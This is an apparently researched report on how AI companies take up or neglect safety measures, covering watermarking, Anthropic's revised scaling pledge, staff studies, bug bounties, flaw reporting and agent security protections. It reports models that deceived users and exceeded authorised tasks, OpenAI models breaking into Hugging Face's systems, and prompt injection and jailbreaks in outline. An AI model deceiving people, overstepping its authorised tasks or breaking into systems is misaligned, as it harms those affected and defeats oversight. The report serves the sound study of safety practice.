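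As far as is publicly known, Anthropic had no text watermark to withhold before the law. It adopted a version of Google's method in August 2026 and applied it worldwide because it had no durable way to limit it to one region. Some customers objected at once. Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) argued that a writing tool should not sacrifice any clarity or quality to embed hidden clues. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU code, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts, and that the drafters had therefore set a threshold of 200 tokens. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports her reply, along with evidence cited by Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge that people engage much less with media once they know AI made it. If that holds for text, customers have a commercial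 reason to dislike even a watermark that does not reduce quality.

Legal adoption has not settled every question about how to implement watermarking. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that six older models may not reliably carry the watermark if a developer changes the settings that control randomness. On Google's developer forum, in *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, someone answering a question about the law corrected an earlier reply and confirmed that text from Google's developer service was marked after all. Google signed the code, but Massin (2026), writing for Google in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, complained that more regulatory complexity could hurt Europe's competitiveness and that too many labels would confuse people.

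### Anthropic rewrites its pledge

Competition can also undo a safeguard that a company has already promised. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged to pause until it had safeguards to match a model's dangers. The third version, published in February 2026, makes any pause depend partly on Anthropic's rivals and separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

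Anthropic made the incentive argument in its new policy. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, it said, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic also said that tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that governments had been slow to regulate. It replaced the old pledge with regular public risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals.

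Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, told Time magazine he worried that, with fixed thresholds gone, danger might rise gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm.

Anthropic's argument is stronger than its critics sometimes allow. In the payoff table, a company that adopts a safeguard alone loses money, and if its customers move to a product without safeguards, the public gains less than expected. But the argument is also very convenient for a company that wants to keep selling its models, and any competitor can use it. A conditional promise works well if each company promises to adopt a safeguard when the other does, and each can check that the other has done so. A clause that only lets a company relax its safeguards when a rival does returns both companies to zero in the payoff table.

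Uuk reports that in July 2026 the EU's AI Office discussed these clauses with companies that had signed its code for general-purpose models. The office said a company could invoke them only in exceptional circumstances, with proper evidence and procedures. How strict this limit is in practice will depend on what the office accepts as evidence that a competitor has released something unsafe.

According to *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), pressure from customers and regulators is also weaker before a model reaches the public, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged testing models in 2026 without safeguards used on public versions.

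### The model OpenAI held back

The best recent evidence against the incentive argument also comes from OpenAI, where safety concerns outweighed competition in at least one case. The company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal also reported more deception and trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

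The decision shows that a frontier developer will sometimes give up a release because of a safety test. But it also fits the private rule, because a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, so OpenAI would have borne much of the harm itself. Outside pressure was also unusually high, because the company's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems only months earlier. The wait was short, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that this model did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests.

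A harder test would be a safeguard that customers dislike and that protects only other people. OpenAI's text watermark was close to that, and the company waited for the law to require it.

### Does safety research handicap the careful?

Some advocates of regulation extend the incentive argument and claim that safety research can backfire if companies are free to ignore it. They argue that when researchers show another safeguard is needed, only cautious companies adopt it. Safeguards use computing power and a failed test can mean retraining a model, so these companies fall behind reckless ones. The reckless companies' better models attract more investment and help them build the next ones, so their lead grows. Eventually, the leading company is a more reckless one than would have led if the researchers had done less. The advocates conclude that more of the money and talent in AI safety should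 go into policy.

The argument is weakest in claiming that safeguards slow a company down substantially, because only some do. Google's watermark added about half a percent to the time needed to generate each token. Training from human feedback made OpenAI's models more popular. A mandatory six-month pause would seriously handicap a company, but much of what safety researchers produce would not.

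The argument also assumes that cautious companies will keep adopting costly safeguards while they fall behind. Anthropic's new policy suggests that they won't. A cautious company may instead rewrite a commitment that threatens its place in the race. That is bad for safety in a different way, since the company keeps up by being less careful. Whether the research did any harm remains unclear.

Research can make existing safeguards cheaper as well as produce new ones. In the example of the $2 million filter, a cheaper design persuaded a company that felt no pressure. Research that lowers costs helps most with the companies that care least, which is the opposite of what the argument predicts.

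Research and regulation are also less separate than the proposed shift of money implies. Europe's rule on marking text would have been much harder to defend in 2026 if Google had not already run a watermark in a product used by millions of people. Anthropic complied by adapting Google's published method.

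## What stops staff from applying safety research?

Cost and competition influence what a company's leaders decide, but engineers, product managers and safety staff have to carry it out. They may not know how to run a particular test, or they may find a problem a week before launch and have no authority to delay the release. Researchers have interviewed and surveyed thousands of people who build AI products, and participants in nearly every study complained that companies give safety and ethics work too little support. Very little of this evidence comes from frontier developers.

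### 161 studies of people who build AI

The fullest account is *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, a review that Wesley Deng and eight co-authors published in August 2026. They looked for peer-reviewed studies from 2018 onwards based on evidence from people working on AI in industry. They started with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations in both directions until they found nothing new. This produced 161 papers, the latest from August 2025.

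Most of the evidence is what staff said about their jobs. Researchers used interviews in 106 of the papers, with an average of 27 people per paper. They used surveys in 28 papers and workshops in 26, with some overlap. Only three papers used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher watches people at work and questions them as they go, and only two used controlled experiments.

Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft makes one of the tools whose spread they report. All nine had written papers that qualified for the review, so they know the field well but were partly assessing their own work.

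### Unpaid work in 2019

Two of the older studies describe responsible AI work before companies began to formalise it. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. All of them worked on responsible AI in some way and directly affected products. Fourteen worked only on responsible AI, and eleven did it on top of their official jobs. Some of these volunteers couldn't work out how to describe the work in their performance reviews.

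Most of the organisations acted only under outside pressure, usually from the press. Some staff learned to use this by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. In several cases, the company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in a model being prepared for release.

One interviewee who raised algorithmic fairness at work kept encountering the question "Whose job is this?" If nobody at a company is responsible for considering a safeguard, it can go unused without anyone deciding against it. Cost and competition don't fully explain this obstacle.

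### Launches, targets and reorganisations

By 2022 more companies had ethics teams, but the teams had little power. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies. The ethics staff found their colleagues mostly friendly, but product managers controlled the time and money and resisted anything that might delay a launch. One interviewee said nobody opposed her suggestions, but teams would tell her they had no time for them before the launch.

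Teams often made this worse by asking for an ethics review after they had trained the model, when any serious change meant missing the deadline. Interviewees who had joined a project at the design stage reported much better experiences. Gabriel, who worked on ethics at a large company, thought joining earlier would have prevented most of the anger, and wondered why teams waited so long to ask.

Performance targets were another obstacle, because companies judged teams on figures such as revenue or monthly users, which a safeguard could lower. James, an intern at a company that depended on keeping users engaged, had to look for proof that leaving a feature alone would lose the company more money than restricting it, but he never saw evidence that strong. Dave, who worked in trust and safety, said that teams often feared a fairness fix would make their model less accurate, but he had not found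 that it did.

Frequent reorganisations also broke up the personal relationships that ethics staff relied on. James had three managers in three months.

Ethics staff who could not order a change had to persuade people, which put their careers at risk. Companies promoted people for meeting targets, and calling loudly for a delay did not help anyone meet them. One interviewee, Dave, left a company where he had started the ethics work. He expected to discover a serious problem just before or after a launch and have to become a whistleblower, with no protection. Several interviewees thought the danger was greater for people from marginalised groups. Many mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist and co-author of the original model card paper, whose departure from Google had made headlines.

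Ali and colleagues also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. The sample is tiny, and some of those companies may not have had such a team. But a product manager who has never heard of the team won't use its advice, however easy it is to follow.

### What has changed since

Much of the volunteer work is now paid. Deng and colleagues found that in the early studies, developers often discovered bias by accident and discussed it informally, if they tested for it at all. Studies published since 2023 more often describe established testing procedures and staff with titles such as AI ethics specialist. Some companies now include documentation in employees' performance targets, so the people who write it get credit.

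Staff now also use more of the tools that researchers have built. Fairness toolkits such as Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AIF360 are free programs that compare how a model treats different groups of people. Many participants in early studies had never heard of these toolkits, but participants in recent studies often already use them and adapt them to their own products.

The early and late studies mostly involved different people, so some of the apparent progress could come from differences in who agreed to take part. Vaast's *Experiencing and addressing the moral ambivalence of developing digital technology* (2025) avoids this problem because it draws on interviews with the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. According to Deng and colleagues, the practitioners saw a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important, whatever their own experience of the work.

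This is better evidence of change than a comparison between separate groups, but it still depends on what people noticed. ChatGPT came out between the two rounds, so participants may have been responding to public debate about AI as well as to changes at their own companies. Deng and colleagues also list Vaast's study among those in which practitioners feared their ethics procedures were turning into box-ticking.

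### What still gets in the way

Staff still need training, even with better tools. More than 120 of the 161 papers report that people, including some whose job it is, lack the knowledge to do this work well. In one study, participants tried to make a model fair by deleting the data on people's sex. This often fails because a hiring model, for example, can still infer sex from a career break or a previous job. Deleting the data also makes it harder to check whether the model treats men and women differently. In another study, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then used the results to argue that their model was fair. They had adopted the toolkit but used it badly, and the results may have made them overconfident.

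More than 120 papers also report that companies give responsible AI lower priority than other development work. Staff interviewed for studies published in 2024 and 2025 still said short deadlines limited them to superficial checks for bias. The problem is worse at start-ups, because they are trying to survive and rarely have a team dedicated to responsible AI.

Other measures do not fit the product or the way people build it. Many fairness toolkits assume a model that sorts cases into categories, such as loans to approve or refuse, and are little help with a chatbot's tone or invented facts. They also focus on the finished model's outputs, although many problems begin earlier, when a team chooses its data or decides what the model should predict. Company guidelines are often too general for an engineer to act on. Deng and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of more than 1,000 senior executives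 in the United States and Europe, which found that their companies struggled to apply published guidelines for much the same reason.

Companies that build products on someone else's model often can't see how its developer trained it, and the developer can't see the data of the people who use the product. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) reports on interviews with 16 people who build software on existing models and a survey of 86. Most participants knew that AI could fail in harmful ways, but many did too little checking when they prepared a project and chose a model. They complained most about a lack of concrete guidance.

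### What interviews can and cannot establish

Interviews are good evidence of how safeguards get dropped. If a product manager tells a fairness specialist that there is no time for a test, the specialist can describe the conversation firsthand. Companies rarely publish such conversations, so researchers would struggle to learn about them any other way. The accounts come from many companies over several years and agree on the main points, so they can't all be the complaints of a few disgruntled employees.

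It is much harder to say how common these obstacles are. Of the 26 people Rakova and colleagues interviewed, 11 (42%) did the work outside their official jobs. Even for a random sample of that size, the 95% confidence interval would be about 26% to 61%, and this sample wasn't random because the researchers found people through referrals. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many of those who declined cited confidentiality agreements or legal advice, so the most secretive companies may be missing. The most frustrated employees may also have been either the most eager or the most afraid to talk.

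The number of papers that report a lack of support doesn't show how common the problem is among staff. If 120 of 161 papers report it, researchers heard the complaint often, but many of them chose to interview the people most likely to make it. Ali and colleagues also cite a 2022 survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors said that they had made recommendations that were not implemented. That figure doesn't show how often recommendations are refused, because it could include an auditor who had 50 accepted and one refused.

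Interviews are even weaker evidence of what would have happened without the obstacle. An employee whose proposal failed may blame a lack of support when the proposal was poor. Managers can also overlook problems. Siva, a director interviewed by Ali and colleagues, had never felt a need to consult the fairness team. He said ethical problems "rarely surface" at his well-managed company, although academics had publicly criticised it several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

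The obstacle that people name may also have a deeper cause. For example, a safety team may be short of staff because the company's leaders have decided that safety is not profitable. Training the existing staff would then change little, because the cause is the incentive. Late reviews and lost contacts are stronger evidence of a separate organisational cause, because the company gains little from either. Reviewing at the design stage, for instance, would often be cheaper for everyone.

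A company could fairly easily test whether late safety review, a common complaint, is a cause of these failures. It could choose half its product teams at random to meet a safety reviewer at the design stage, leave the rest to the usual review before launch, and count how many known problems each group still had at release. If the first group had far fewer, late review would be a cause. Researchers have rarely run experiments like this, probably because they need a company's permission and most companies have little reason to give it.

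### From product teams to frontier developers

Most of the 161 studies concern older kinds of AI, such as models that score or classify people. Deng and colleagues say it is unclear how far the findings apply to companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, and they call for studies inside those companies.

Some of these obstacles are probably smaller at frontier developers. These companies employ many safety specialists and invented some of the methods they use, so lack of knowledge should matter less. Their safety frameworks also give test results a formal role in release decisions, whereas most of the staff interviewed by Ali and colleagues had no such process. Safety concerns stopped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved after poor results in alignment tests.

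Pressure to launch probably carries over to AI companies, judging by what former employees say. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling future, more powerful AI, resigned in May 2024 and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of its computing resources, but Leike said the team had been "struggling for compute" (Lawfare). For researchers who need to run experiments on large models, a shortage of computing power is much like the shortage of time and staff in the older studies.

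David Robinson made a similar complaint in an October 2026 essay for The Atlantic announcing his resignation from OpenAI. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches in three and a half years there, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who tried to make good choices, but said the company "sprints from one launch to the next" and was not taking enough care. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that OpenAI's habit of releasing a product, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards "guarantees periodic failures". He added that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable, and gave the break-in at Hugging Face as an example.

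*OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Robinson wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow planning prevent one person's mistake from causing a disaster. According to the article, OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

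Robinson's account deserves weight because he worked on the safety reports himself and had no obvious reason to flatter or attack his colleagues. But people who resign in protest are among the least satisfied employees, and those who think the company is careful enough seldom write essays about it. His account also differs from the older studies because he held a paid safety role at a company with formal tests and many specialists, and he still thought the pace of launches left too little time for care. If he is right, hiring more safety staff will not be enough. Most of the measures in OpenAI's reply would add safeguards without slowing the launches, though its promise about capability could slow them if the company keeps it.

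## Does it matter who proposes a measure, and through which channel?

Robinson could at least argue from inside OpenAI for more caution. An outsider first has to get an employee to read a proposal and take it seriously, which may depend on the outsider's reputation and the channel they use. Reputation made a large difference in a good experiment on academic reviewing. There is less evidence about AI companies, but most channels for sending them proposals leave them free to ignore what they receive.

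### One paper under two names

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) measured how much an author's name sways reviewers, using a finance paper that Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua wrote together. Smith, who won the Nobel Memorial Prize in economics in 2002, had about 54,000 citations by December 2021, while Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same institute, had 42. Both were on the team that ran the experiment.

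The editor of a finance journal invited 3,299 researchers to review the paper, and 534 sent in reports. The cleanest comparison comes from 313 of them, who did not know who had written the paper when they agreed to review it. Each then received a manuscript with Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name on it.

| Name on the manuscript | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor changes |
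|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65.4% | 9.9% |
| None | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Smith | 22.6% | 58.8% |

Reviewers who saw Smith's name even judged the figures and tables to be better, though these were the same in every copy. They had little to gain from flattery, because Smith would never learn who they were. Huber and colleagues think the reviewers assumed that a famous economist's paper was good.

In normal reviewing, the penalty for being unknown may be smaller than the table suggests, because reviewers who agreed after seeing Inoua's name in the invitation were more lenient. Their verdicts did not differ significantly from those on the anonymous version. Smith's advantage remained, and it began with the invitation. Among people who answered, 38.5% agreed to review when the invitation named Smith, compared with 28.5% when it named Inoua.

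The experiment involved only one paper at one journal. Because Inoua had a university post, it also can't show how reviewers would treat someone with no institution. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* provides weaker but broader evidence from computer science. It covers 21,535 articles from 71 leading conferences and reports that newcomers to a conference were under-represented where reviewers could see authors' names. Conferences that hide names may differ in other ways, although the analysis adjusted for their size, age and reputation.

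Huber and colleagues' reviewers had also agreed to read the paper. A busy manager at an AI company can stop at the name.

### When reputation is a sensible shortcut

Suppose testing a proposed safeguard costs a company $20,000 in staff time, and a safeguard that works is worth $500,000 to it. If 10% of proposals from well-known researchers work, testing one is worth $50,000 on average. If only 2% of strangers' proposals work, testing one is worth $10,000 on average, which is less than the test costs. The company should therefore ignore strangers' proposals, even if it has no bias against strangers.

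Suppose 100 proposals a year come from well-known researchers, and 10 of them work, while 1,000 come from strangers, and 20 of them work. If the company tests only the first group, it makes a sensible decision every time but still misses two thirds of the proposals that work. It also never learns whether its 2% estimate for strangers was right. Testing a few of their proposals at random would be an easy way to find out.

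The answer changes if checking gets cheaper. If a stranger's demonstration cuts the cost of a test to $5,000, the company should run the test. Reputation should therefore matter less for a reported flaw than for a proposed method. Anyone can paste in a prompt that is supposed to break a chatbot's safeguards and see what happens, but checking a claim that a new training method makes models more honest could take weeks of computing.

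### Testimony from AI safety researchers

There seems to be no similar experiment on AI safety proposals, so nobody can say how heavily companies discount those from people without a doctorate, a known employer or peer-reviewed papers. The available evidence is testimony, including a useful 2022 exchange in the comments on *Ways to buy time*, a post by Orpheus16, Olive Branch and Thomas Larsen on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write.

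Rohin Shah, who worked on safety at an AI company, described asking at least 19 people to argue for working on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Only two gave arguments that Shah didn't find clearly flawed. Many had no good answer when Shah asked why future models wouldn't just keep doing what users wanted, as InstructGPT basically did. Another commenter, LawrenceC, who had tried something similar, complained that people cited unusual papers as if they were settled science.

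Shah's account suggests that weak arguments are a bigger problem than missing degrees. But Shah was the only judge and didn't say what qualifications the 19 had. A third commenter objected that people can do good technical work without having practised making the general case for it, and could probably learn to do so in a few months. The exercise also tested how well people could argue that AI is dangerous, which is a different skill from designing a safeguard.

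LawrenceC suggested that outsiders' criticisms of alignment proposals had so little effect on companies because many did not address what the companies were doing, some used the wrong vocabulary, and some appeared where few company staff would see them. A doctorate in machine learning or a friend at the company would help with all three problems.

### Why good ideas don't sink in

Sometimes a company misses a good proposal because nobody there understands it. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) defined the term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, take it in and apply it commercially. They argued that it depends largely on what the firm already knows. In one study they cite, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned another, LISP, much more effectively than beginners did, partly because they understood programming concepts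 better.

Firms that do their own research are also better at using other people's, so a company's safety team is valuable partly because it helps the company judge outside work. A company that cuts the team loses some of its ability to do so, and Cohen and Levinthal warn that a firm that invests too little early on may never catch up.

Many organisations rely on "gatekeepers", employees who follow outside research and explain it to their colleagues. This works only if the colleagues know enough to understand the explanation. It works badly when a field is changing fast, because one person can't always tell who needs a new result. A paper on AI agents that misuse passwords might matter most to the security team, but the gatekeeper who reads it may work with the alignment researchers. Cohen and Levinthal recommend exposing a fairly broad range of staff to outside ideas in fast-changing fields.

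Lack of knowledge can't explain every unused safeguard, since OpenAI understood its text watermark perfectly well.

Experts who know a subject well can also ignore outsiders. Engineers call this "not invented here", the belief that nobody outside the group could produce anything important to its work. The classic study, Katz and Allen's *An Empirical Test of the Not Invented Here (NIH) Syndrome* (1980; journal version 1982), covered 50 project groups in the research laboratory of a large American corporation. On one random day a week for 15 weeks, staff listed everyone they had talked to about work. Managers rated each group's performance on a seven-point scale.

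Groups whose members had worked together for an average of less than 1.5 years scored 4.29. Those between 1.5 and five years scored between 4.8 and 4.9, and the ten groups above five years scored 4.07. Among the 30 groups that averaged at least 2.5 years, those that had been together longer also talked less to professionals outside the company. The correlation was −0.32, so time together accounted for about a tenth of the variation in outside contact.

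Katz and Allen's study gives modest support to the well-known idea that groups reject proposals from outside. It counted conversations but did not measure whether anyone rejected an outside proposal. Members of older groups also talked less to each other, which is odd if the groups had become insular. Among the 12 groups doing development work, reduced contact with other parts of the company, such as marketing and manufacturing, could account for some of the decline in performance, but reduced contact with outside professionals could not.

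More recent evidence suggests the attitude is common. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Beating 'Not Invented Here' Syndrome* cites a survey in which only 16% of 565 innovation projects were entirely free of it. Projects with more of it were less likely to succeed.

Few teams at frontier developers can have been together for five years, so stale teams are probably not their main difficulty. Secrecy may be a bigger one, because outsiders can't easily build on unpublished work or avoid repeating it.

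### Six ways in

An outsider with a safety proposal, or evidence that a model is dangerous, has roughly six ways to reach an AI company.

| Channel | Who can use it | Must the company answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Published paper | Anyone | No |
| Job or secondment | People the company accepts | No, though colleagues are harder to ignore |
| Paid evaluation | Testers the company chooses | As far as the contract requires; some EU duties to explain |
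| Bug bounty | Usually anyone, sometimes by invitation | Only if its policy promises a reply |
| Flaw report outside a bounty | Anyone, at some legal risk | Usually no |
| Government testing institute | The institute's staff | Usually no, unless a regulator has legal powers |

**Papers.** Publishing is the most open route and the easiest to ignore. Shah's impression was that researchers mostly learn about each other's work by talking, often well before publication, so an author without contacts learns of other work late and may have their own overlooked. Published research can still influence a company, as Google's watermarking method influenced Anthropic, but this can take years. In 2016, researchers published the first attack that copies a model by sending it queries. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) studied the policies of 264 AI vendors on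 reporting flaws and found that Google and Microsoft were the first to state that they would accept reports of such attacks, in 2023. Either company may have worked on the problem before then without changing its policy.

**Jobs and secondments.** Shah advised people who wanted to help write safety standards to join a company, or at least talk to its staff a great deal, because outsiders don't know which standards would be practical. An employee can also see confidential results and try an idea on the company's own models, but loses some independence, since employees usually can't publish what they like. A secondment, in which an outsider works inside a company for a limited time, could offer some of the same access. METR's assessment inside a frontier developer in March 2026 was a step in that direction. People also move from companies to government. Britain's AI Security Institute has hired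 from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so it presumably knows whom to contact there. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models praise the institute for this hiring.

A company that pays for an evaluation will probably read the results, but it also chooses who does the testing. OpenAI selects members of its network of outside testers by application and decides which of them to commission, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*. Some members may work as little as five to ten hours a year. Under the EU code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company must tell the EU's AI Office whether and how independent evaluators' findings influenced its decision to go ahead with a model, though the evaluators may not hear that explanation. The code is voluntary, but companies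 can use it to comply with the AI Act.

A bug bounty pays outsiders who find faults. Piao and colleagues found that 40% of 264 vendors ran one, while 36% had no public way to report a flaw. Among companies that supply AI models, only 8% lacked a reporting channel. But most policies were written for ordinary software. Only 48 of the 264 vendors had policies that mentioned AI flaws, and the first of these, published by Tripadvisor in December 2018, excluded such flaws.

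Vendors mainly welcome reports of faults that threaten their systems or property. All nine vendors whose policies mentioned unauthorised data access accepted reports of it. But only three of the eleven that mentioned jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) accepted reports of them, as did only one of the seven that mentioned invented facts. Google said it excluded jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. These are sensible reasons not to pay for every jailbreak, but a jailbreak that helps someone build a weapon affects many people besides the user. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the publicly reported incidents that Piao and colleagues examined, yet only 5% of vendors accepted reports about such content.

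A bug bounty can cover safety if a company wants it to. Anthropic, for example, has used one to look for universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of request. But a bounty is less useful to someone with a new safeguard to propose, because it rewards people for finding faults. However, three of the vendors most open to reports of AI flaws also asked researchers to suggest a remedy.

Policies that mentioned AI flaws were also more likely to include a timetable for responding (65%, against 31% of other policies). The sample runs to August 2025, and most of the companies in it are not frontier developers.

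If a flaw isn't covered by a company's bug bounty, the finder can report it anyway. Some vendors, including OpenAI at the time of the study, directed such reports to a separate form or address and paid nothing for them. Piao and colleagues describe an earlier case in which researchers found that a single hidden character could disrupt several companies' language software. The researchers got little response, and most of the companies didn't fix the problem at the time.

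CyberScoop reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both given government researchers access to models, and that the researchers found weaknesses the companies had missed. Government institutes have expertise and names that companies recognise, but Britain's has no rules to enforce. Most of the serious outside findings that Casper and colleagues counted got no public response, and their count included findings from government institutes. The EU's AI Office has more power. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, demand access to models or order a recall, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Outsiders who persuade the office that a flaw is serious may get an answer from the company that they couldn't get themselves.

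### Legal protection for people who report flaws

Testing a model without permission can get a researcher into trouble. Companies' terms of service often forbid "reverse engineering" or automated data collection, which, read broadly, could cover ordinary safety research. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports that companies have suspended researchers who reported flaws, and that none of the seven leading developers it covers offered comprehensive protection. Even a company's promise not to sue could be vague. Meta and Anthropic each reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, according to the Knight Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*.

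*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a March 2025 paper by 34 researchers, proposed a better system for reporting flaws in AI models. Two of the 34 summarise it in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025). They say that many researchers never report the flaws they find, or tell only one developer, although other companies' models often have the same flaw. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes the usual alternatives as a private email that disappears or a public shaming on social media.

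The group's first proposal is a standard report form. A researcher would name the system, describe the flaw, explain how to reproduce it and identify the policy it violates. If a chatbot produces harmful answers only some of the time, the report should include how often. The form would especially help unknown researchers, because an engineer could check their claims without knowing anything about them.

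The group also wants companies to promise that researchers who follow published rules won't face legal action or account bans. Companies would pay for reports of safety flaws as well as security flaws. A new coordination centre would pass each report to every company affected and, after a delay, to the public, because publishing a flaw shared by five models is dangerous when only one company has fixed it. Johnson notes in *Responsible AI Regulation Supporting Independent Researchers* that the paper also asks governments to favour systems open to outside testing when they buy AI.

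Companies have since adopted parts of this, or something close to it. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties for other companies, launched standard legal terms for AI research. A company that adopts them agrees not to sue good-faith testers, exempts them from some of its terms of service and supports them if someone else sues, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*. The terms cover only systems that the company owns or controls. CyberScoop's report on the launch names no frontier developer that had signed up, and says that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control of their own programmes. Anthropic asks researchers to give it notice before publishing a flaw, but says it supports their right to publish and only wants to agree the timing.

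The EU code gives independent evaluators the strongest protection. Companies that sign it must give an adequate number of them free access to their most capable released models. The companies may not retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not misusing customers' data. They also can't delay publication for more than 30 business days, except in rare cases, such as when publishing a finding would increase the risk. But each company publishes its own criteria for choosing evaluators, so a researcher without credentials could still be refused access. The code's drafters expected only about 5 to 15 companies to fall under these rules, although those companies have the most dangerous models.

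The coordination centre is further from adoption. In April 2025 its proposers were still discussing a pilot with possible partners. It is also the part that no company can adopt alone, because it depends on rivals acting on the same reports.

### Ideas that outsiders can't test

Companies can reasonably ignore many outside proposals because nobody has shown that the proposals work. A method that improves a small model may fail on a much larger one, and it is far easier to have an idea than to test it. A company's own researchers are probably already competing to get their methods into the next model.

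Outsiders reply that they can't run the missing tests because they lack frontier models and computing power. Both sides are right, so a proposal can go unused for lack of tests that nobody with the right equipment will run. Training from human feedback avoided this problem because some of its inventors worked at OpenAI.

The access an outsider needs depends on the proposal. A researcher can test a filter for dangerous requests with an ordinary account or a model that anyone can download. A program that checks a model's reasoning for signs of deception needs the full reasoning, which companies often hide. Testing a new training method requires a model to train, and hardly anyone outside the companies can afford a frontier model.

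The EU code would help with the filter and the reasoning monitor, because it gives the evaluators it covers access to the model's written reasoning, where it exists, and to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. But this access is for checking the risks of released models, and the code does not give anyone the means to train a new one.

A company could run an outsider's experiment itself and publish the result without handing over the model. It would have to choose among many proposals, and it would probably favor well-known proposers unless the names were hidden from the people choosing.

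## Is the research ready to use?

Many outside proposals would probably fail even if companies tested them all, because a method that works in a paper can still be too slow, fragile or annoying to use in a product. According to the readiness explanation, such problems cause much of the slow adoption, and researchers share the blame. The security of AI agents is a good area in which to check this explanation, because one study has compared the protections researchers write about with those companies use.

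### What 21 agent systems use

An AI agent acts for its user, for example by running commands, editing files or browsing the web. It can do damage if it misreads a request, or if an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file it reads (prompt injection). *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examines 59 academic papers and 21 widely used agent systems, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, and sorts the protections found in them into five kinds.

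| Protection | How it works | Papers | Systems, out of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on scope | The user sets which files, tools and networks the agent may touch | 4 | 16 |
| Approval at run time | The agent stops and asks before it acts | 5 | 15 |
| Written policies | Someone writes rules for the agent | 13 | 14 |
| Trust labels | Labels show how far to trust each source or tool, and the system restricts what the agent does with untrusted ones | 8 | 0 |
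| Intent checks | The system compares the agent's actions with what the user asked for | 5 | 0 |

Academics and companies both favour written policies, but even here they differ in how they write and enforce them. Academics mostly design formal rules that a separate program enforces. Some companies let users write rules in plain English and rely on the agent to follow them. Wang and colleagues consider this no better than asking the agent to promise to behave.

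Wang and colleagues argue that the companies chose well. They say 21 independently built systems ended up with similar protections because experience had shown that human judgement was more reliable than any automatic substitute. A request such as "fix this bug" doesn't specify which files the agent may change, so even a very capable model may be unable to tell whether an action fits the request. A rule that limits the agent to one folder doesn't need interpreting. Published defences have often failed when other researchers tested them, and an attack that works on an AI model may also work on a second model that guards it.

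However, common use is weak evidence that approval prompts work. The makers of rival coding tools watch each other, so their choices were probably not very independent. Approval prompts are also easy to build and shift some of the responsibility for mistakes to the user, so companies would have had reasons to choose them even if they hardly worked. Wang and colleagues themselves think the prompts work badly, because a single coding task can trigger dozens of them and users stop reading them.

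### Approval prompts put to the test

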